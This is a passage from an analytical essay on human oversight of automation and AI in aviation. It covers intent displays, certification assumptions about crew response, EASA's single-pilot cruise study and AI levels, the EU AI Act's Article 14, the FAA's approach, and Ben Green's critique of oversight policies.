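| Guardrails | The backup, by degrees | The pilot can disengage it |
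| Haptic shared control | Whoever applies more force | Steering against the automation |
| Traded control | The driver, after a light push | The same push |

### Showing what the controller is about to do

A driver may have enough authority to override the automation without knowing why the car is resisting. The Delft drivers said they understood the automation best when they could see in advance what it was going to do. Several could tell from a gentle pull on the wheel where the car was heading, but strong forces and sudden jerks confused them. George and colleagues recommend that designers use touch, sight or sound to show drivers what the automation is going to do. Their experiment didn't compare drives with and without such cues, so the recommendation is based on what drivers said.

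The racing study used a display with separate visual cues showing how the filter was changing each control. Both filters had the cues, so the comparison between them was fair, but the study could not show whether the cues helped.

The Boeing 777's pitch limit indicator marks how far the pilot can raise the nose before the stall warning. Rogers thought it made the best attitude easy to find, but holding that attitude still took skill, and his pilots were more consistent in the A330, where the software held it for them. Rogers noted that the 777 gave pilots no similar indication when they reached the 2.5 g load limit, and that airliners usually have no instrument that shows load. A pilot with the authority to exceed the limit could not tell by how much, and Rogers says that fear of overstressing an aircraft can delay a recovery.

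A display can also give people more time to respond. Airbus says that its H160 helicopter warns pilots five to seven seconds before it enters a vortex ring state, in which the main rotor loses lift. That is longer than the average takeover time in most of the driving experiments, so it could be enough for a simple response. However, the figure does not measure how well pilots use the warning.

The evidence that displays of intent help people take over is therefore limited, as was the evidence for clearer displays in the meta-analysis of automation failures. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give two groups of pilots the same controller and the same unexpected failure, show only one group what the controller is about to do, and time how long each group takes to make the right correction.

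Guardrails already calculates most of what such a display would need: the remaining margin, the backup's share of control and the path of the backup turn. A learned policy has no written plan to display, but a computer can simulate its next ten seconds and draw the path the aircraft would follow. This shows the pilot where the aircraft is going but not why, and it is only as accurate as the simulation. The backup's share may be more useful than the predicted path. If it climbs to 30 per cent every time the policy nears the fence, the pilot has a reason to disconnect the policy while there is still plenty of margin.

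## Do rules that require human oversight secure real control?

An aircraft maker has to fit a display or an override only if a regulator requires one or the safety analysis fails without it. In that analysis, regulators let engineers assume that the crew will deal with many failures. Newer rules on AI call for human oversight more explicitly. Under either kind of rule, people have real control only if somebody has checked that they can do the job the rule gives them.

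### How engineers count on the crew

To certify an airliner, the manufacturer lists the ways the aircraft's systems could fail and sorts the failures by severity. More severe failures must be rarer. US and European regulators use nearly the same severity scale, which is based partly on how a failure affects the pilots.

| Class | Effect | Highest permitted rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
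| Major | Much more work, or conditions that make the crew less efficient | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | So much work or distress that nobody can rely on the crew to do its tasks accurately or completely | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft, with many deaths | About 1 in a billion, and never from a single failure |

Engineers may count on the crew's response when they classify a failure's severity. Even if a failure would destroy the aircraft if nobody acted, they can call it major instead of catastrophic when pilots can overcome it in time, without exceptional skill or strength and without neglecting other tasks. The rules then allow the failure to happen 10,000 times as often. Boeing made this kind of judgement about 737 MAX pilots.

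Let p be the rate of the failure and q the share of crews that don't cope with it. The rate of crashes is then

p × q

The "major" class permits a failure once in 100,000 flight hours. At that rate, fewer than 1 in 10,000 failures can end in a crash if crashes are to stay below the limit for catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion hours. The A330's loss of airspeed readings caused one crash in at least 29 known events. If a "major" failure occurred as often as permitted and led to a crash in 1 of 29 cases, it would cause a crash about every 2.9 million hours, a rate about 345 times the limit. Counting unreported events would lower that rate, but thousands would have to be missing from the record to bring it down to the limit.

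Regulators have not asked engineers to estimate q, and their guidance treats numerical predictions of pilot error as unfeasible. It has allowed engineers to assume that pilots will respond correctly if they can recognise the warning and their workload isn't excessive, which amounts to setting q at zero. A newer rule, which Europe adopted first and the US adopted in 2013, does cover the equipment the crew uses. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and must let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. That comes close to a legal requirement for information and authority, though the rule doesn't specify how much time a pilot should have.

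### When nobody can respond

If no human operator can respond, q is 1, and engineers have to classify every failure by its effect when nobody corrects it. They also have to count the pilot's collapse as a failure.

Aviation doctors already have a calculation for this, known as the 1 per cent rule. A pilot with a 1 per cent chance of becoming incapacitated in a year has a chance of roughly 1 in a million in any one hour. About a tenth of a flight is close enough to the ground for a sudden collapse to be an immediate danger, and the other pilot is assumed to fail to recover the aircraft about once in 100 such cases. The risk of a crash is therefore

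1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion per hour

If one pilot flies alone and nothing replaces the second, both of the later factors disappear and the risk rises a thousandfold. An automatic system would have to save the aircraft in at least 999 of every 1,000 incapacitations to bring the risk back to the original figure.

*Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US records from the 1980s in which 51 pilots on scheduled airline flights became incapacitated, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and similar flights had 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. The single-pilot aircraft had nothing like today's automatic landing systems, so the comparison shows the value of having a backup more than the value of having a human as the backup.

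These calculations cover only the failures somebody thought to list, but crews also deal with unlisted events. If an airline removes the crew, it loses their ability to handle those events, yet the numbers in the safety analysis stay the same.

### Is one pilot enough in the cruise?

On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest in turn. Manufacturers have proposed using only two pilots, with one flying alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA, the European regulator, commissioned a study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, June 2025) examined whether the arrangement would be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls.

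The researchers tested a concept that leaves one pilot alone for up to 150 minutes, including the time the other takes to wake up and hear a briefing. They first described how two pilots handle a list of situations, from a call to air traffic control to an engine failure, and then went through the list again with one pilot asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments, one on sleepiness and boredom in an A320 simulator and one on normal flight and failures in an A350 simulator.

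Staying awake was the most obvious difficulty. In the A320 experiment, 80 per cent of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. They also said they were bored throughout.

Somebody or something also has to notice if the lone pilot is no longer fit to fly. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to spot a subtle, simulated incapacitation. They found no instrument that could measure every form of incapacitation. Software can look for illogical commands, but a pilot in the cruise may have no reason to give a command for a long time. A flight attendant who looks in every 15 minutes could take that long to discover the problem, and many cargo flights have no flight attendants.

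Waking the other pilot doesn't immediately restore a crew of two, because people can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. Air France 447 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected. A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and in that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the danger and put on a mask.

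One remedy is a rule that bars a newly woken pilot from taking part in decisions for a fixed period. Most participants in one experiment found this hard to comply with, and thought it especially unrealistic if the person waking up was the captain. But letting pilots decide for themselves when they are ready isn't safe either, because people are poor judges of their own sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

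The lone pilot also has nobody to check his work. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and nobody noticed the mistake until the other pilot returned. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace this kind of check in general.

Some results were favorable. Pilots flying alone in the A320 simulator rated their workload as comfortable or lower. Crews who had just cut short a solo period handled an engine fire as well as crews who had not, although the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Pilots may also already fly alone while a colleague naps for up to 45 minutes and then takes 20 minutes to recover. The proposal would extend this existing practice considerably.

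Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA said it could not be "sufficiently demonstrated" with the current cockpit design and within the limits of the research. Neither statement means the researchers showed that one-pilot cruise is more dangerous. The experiments were small, and manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so nobody outside those companies could judge how well the systems would work. It seems right that those who want to remove a safeguard should have to supply that evidence.

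### Unions, manufacturers and the smart cockpit

Pilots' unions welcomed the result. Tanja Harter, president of the European Cockpit Association, said it "confirms our long-standing concerns", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The association told FLYER that the idea had stalled for now. Unions also have jobs to protect, but the independent researchers agreed with them on this point.

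Manufacturers argue that one pilot could manage the cruise using the automation already in cockpits, with some additions and new procedures and training. In a 2022 presentation that Rutten and colleagues cite, Airbus said it aimed to design aircraft that cope with a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, need less work from the crew and recover better from failures, while preserving the pilot's role and responsibilities. These aims are reasonable, and several would also make two-pilot flights safer. The commercial case is less clear, since the researchers expected no savings unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' hours.

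EASA has taken up the part that both sides can accept. It now wants manufacturers to develop a "Smart Cockpit", which would reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness, and to prove its value on flights that still have two pilots. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the agency made one-pilot cruise part of this work instead of starting separate rulemaking. EASA could return to one-pilot cruise later with records from real flights.

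The companion report on flying whole trips with one pilot found a deeper problem. If that pilot collapses during take-off or landing, automation has to take over almost at once, select an airport and land, so the aircraft must be able to fly itself. The pilot would mostly monitor it, but after hours of inactivity might suddenly have to make a decision that nobody could have foreseen. Rutten and colleagues also considered a second pilot on the ground. One who helped a single flight throughout would save nothing, while one who watched several flights would depend on a secure radio link and might be just as bored as the pilot on board. They did not rule out single-pilot flights, but said that at least these problems would have to be solved first.

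### Europe's levels of AI

The one-pilot study was about how many people should supervise conventional automation. For AI, EASA first asks what role the person has. EASA (2026), a paper for an Asia-Pacific aviation conference, describes four levels. The examples in the table are illustrative and do not come from EASA.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without taking part in decisions | A program that sorts maintenance data |
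| 1, assistance | Helps a person gather information or decide | An aid that compares airports for a diversion |
| 2, human-AI teaming | Takes decisions or actions automatically while a person oversees it | A learned controller that flies while the pilot supervises |
| 3, advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | An air taxi that steers itself round a storm |

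The person is in the loop at Level 1, on the loop at Level 2 and largely out of the loop at Level 3. A higher level is not necessarily more dangerous. A Level 1 aid that recommends the wrong airport to a tired pilot could do more harm than a Level 3 drone over an empty field.

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, covering Levels 1 and 2, on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes them as the first of two stages, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* says they set technology-neutral requirements, including for human oversight. EASA says that putting somebody "in the loop" is not enough, and that oversight must give a person a clear and workable role, with training, responsibility, alerts, an override and a way to recover.

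In that list, an override provides authority, alerts provide information and training provides skill. The list only implies the fourth means of intervention, time, since a role is hardly workable if nobody can perform it fast enough. A rule would be harder to satisfy on paper alone if it required the manufacturer to state how many seconds a crew has to intervene and to show that ordinary crews need fewer.

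EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. This would have been worth asking about the 737 MAX. EASA also suggests asking how applicants will detect declining performance after a system enters service. This matters because a controller's surroundings may change even when its weights are fixed.

In June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 3 of its AI concept paper, which is non-binding. It extends the earlier guidance to reinforcement learning and to Level 3. For most machine learning, EASA wants evidence of how developers selected and labelled their data, because a model's behaviour depends on it. Reinforcement learning uses no fixed set of labelled examples, so an inspector would have to examine the simulator and the reward with the same care.

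At Level 3 the person may be remote or absent. Training and overrides can't help someone who isn't there, so control then depends on limits set in advance. EASA asks applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. The question is sensible, but asking applicants doesn't settle the answer.

Neither EASA's proposed rules nor its concept paper was final in September 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments on the proposed rules had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal, still to come, is meant to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The consultation on the concept paper closed on 12 August, and in September the agency still called it a proposed issue. So the products now on show are mostly modest. Ryan describes a cockpit aid from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps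 crews compare options. The company says that the pilot "remains the decision-maker".

### Does Article 14 apply in a cockpit?

The proposed rules are also meant to bring the requirements of the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, into aviation. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

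This list is demanding, and it places duties on designers as well as on the person at the controls. But the stop button it describes should halt the system in a safe state, and an aircraft, unlike a factory machine, cannot halt safely in the air. The equivalent for an aircraft is a trusted backup that keeps flying, or a pilot who is ready to take over.

Article 14 applies to an airliner's flight controls only indirectly, through aviation safety law. Article 108 of the Act amends that law so that aviation regulators must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write rules. EASA says its November 2025 proposal responds to those requirements. Manufacturers will therefore have to satisfy whatever version of Article 14 EASA's final rules include. Regulators only have to take Article 14 into account, so they could adapt its stop-button requirement sensibly but could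 also weaken its other requirements.

The Act excludes military systems. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons, and a group of experts has a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement. Its drafts have referred to human judgement and control that suit the context, a looser phrase than Article 36's demand for control over each attack. The group's work has no outcome yet, and the treaty's review conference is due to consider it in November 2026. Because the group works by consensus, a single government can block any definition that would restrict its own weapons.

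### The American approach

The United States has no AI-specific certification rules for aircraft. In 2024 the FAA published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI. The agency proposes to build on existing safety requirements and move in small steps, starting with lower-risk uses. It calls systems that are fixed after training *learned* AI and those that keep adapting in use *learning* AI. This distinction matters more than EASA's levels when a pilot has to take over.

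The FAA also tells engineers not to personify AI and to treat it as a tool, while EASA writes of human-AI teaming. The difference is partly vocabulary, since EASA also expects a human to oversee the system. But calling the system a teammate suggests that it can share the blame, so the FAA's wording is safer for keeping responsibility with people.

US regulators have paid more attention to whether pilots can still fly by hand. In 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots do so when conditions were suitable. It issued another alert in 2017 and a longer circular on managing the flight path in 2022. These are recommendations, which an airline may decline to follow.

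A binding US rule requires airlines to give pilots simulator practice in flying slowly by hand, flying without reliable airspeed readings, and recovering from a full stall or an extreme attitude. The copilots of Air France 447 had not had such practice at high altitude. European airlines must also train pilots to recover from upsets, so the US and Europe differ less in their training rules than in their plans for AI.

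Such rules ensure hours of practice, which are easy to count, more than they ensure skill. The experiments with surprise emergencies suggested that a pilot who has just read "stall recovery" on the day's training plan can satisfy the rule without showing how he would handle an unexpected stall on a real flight. Regulators could make some of the exercises unannounced at little extra cost.

The US also requires at least two pilots on scheduled airliners. This rule is cruder than a list of oversight functions, but an inspector can check it by looking into the cockpit.

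### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green thinks oversight rules often do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require officials to supervise algorithms, such as those that estimate for judges whether a defendant will reoffend. Some of the policies forbid decisions made solely by computer, some require that officials be allowed to overrule the algorithm, and some call for the official's contribution to be meaningful.

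Green's first objection is that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. Experiments suggest that they defer to bad advice, override good advice and are poor at telling the two apart. His second is that the policies make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. An agency that could not defend using the algorithm alone can point to the official who checks it. If something goes wrong, the official becomes a "moral crumple zone" and takes the blame, so the rule protects the agency and the vendor better than it protects the public.

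He would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case and reject it. An agency shouldn't justify using a system by pretending that people can oversee it.

A flawed human check may be worse than none because, as Green argues, it may be the reason the system was approved. If a supervisor catches a tenth of an algorithm's errors, but the agency would not have bought the algorithm without a supervisor, the oversight rule has allowed the other nine-tenths to occur.

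A better reply is that an oversight rule can work as a test that systems can fail. Pilots are selected and trained for the task, and regulators can put them in a simulator with the actual equipment. When EASA's researchers did something like this for one-pilot cruise, the proposal did not pass, so the requirement for human oversight blocked a design rather than legitimising it. Green could fairly answer that the study did what he recommends, and that the phrase "human oversight" did not guarantee such a study.

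The study met his demand for evidence better than his demand for public review. Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement*, records that manufacturers, airlines and pilots' associations were all in the consultation group. But the subject was so sensitive that EASA kept the project out of public conferences and asked the project team to stop updating its website. EASA did publish the reports, which let outsiders see how much the manufacturers had withheld.

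Green's criticism applies more strongly to ordinary safety analysis, in which engineers may treat a pilot's correct response as certain. That assumption has been part of aviation for decades, and it can justify a less reliable system in just the way he describes. The remedy is to test the assumption with ordinary crews who aren't warned about the failure, and to keep the failure in a lower severity class only if enough of them respond correctly. Even a good result would become less reliable as pilots lose practice, so regulators would have to repeat the test while the aircraft is in service.
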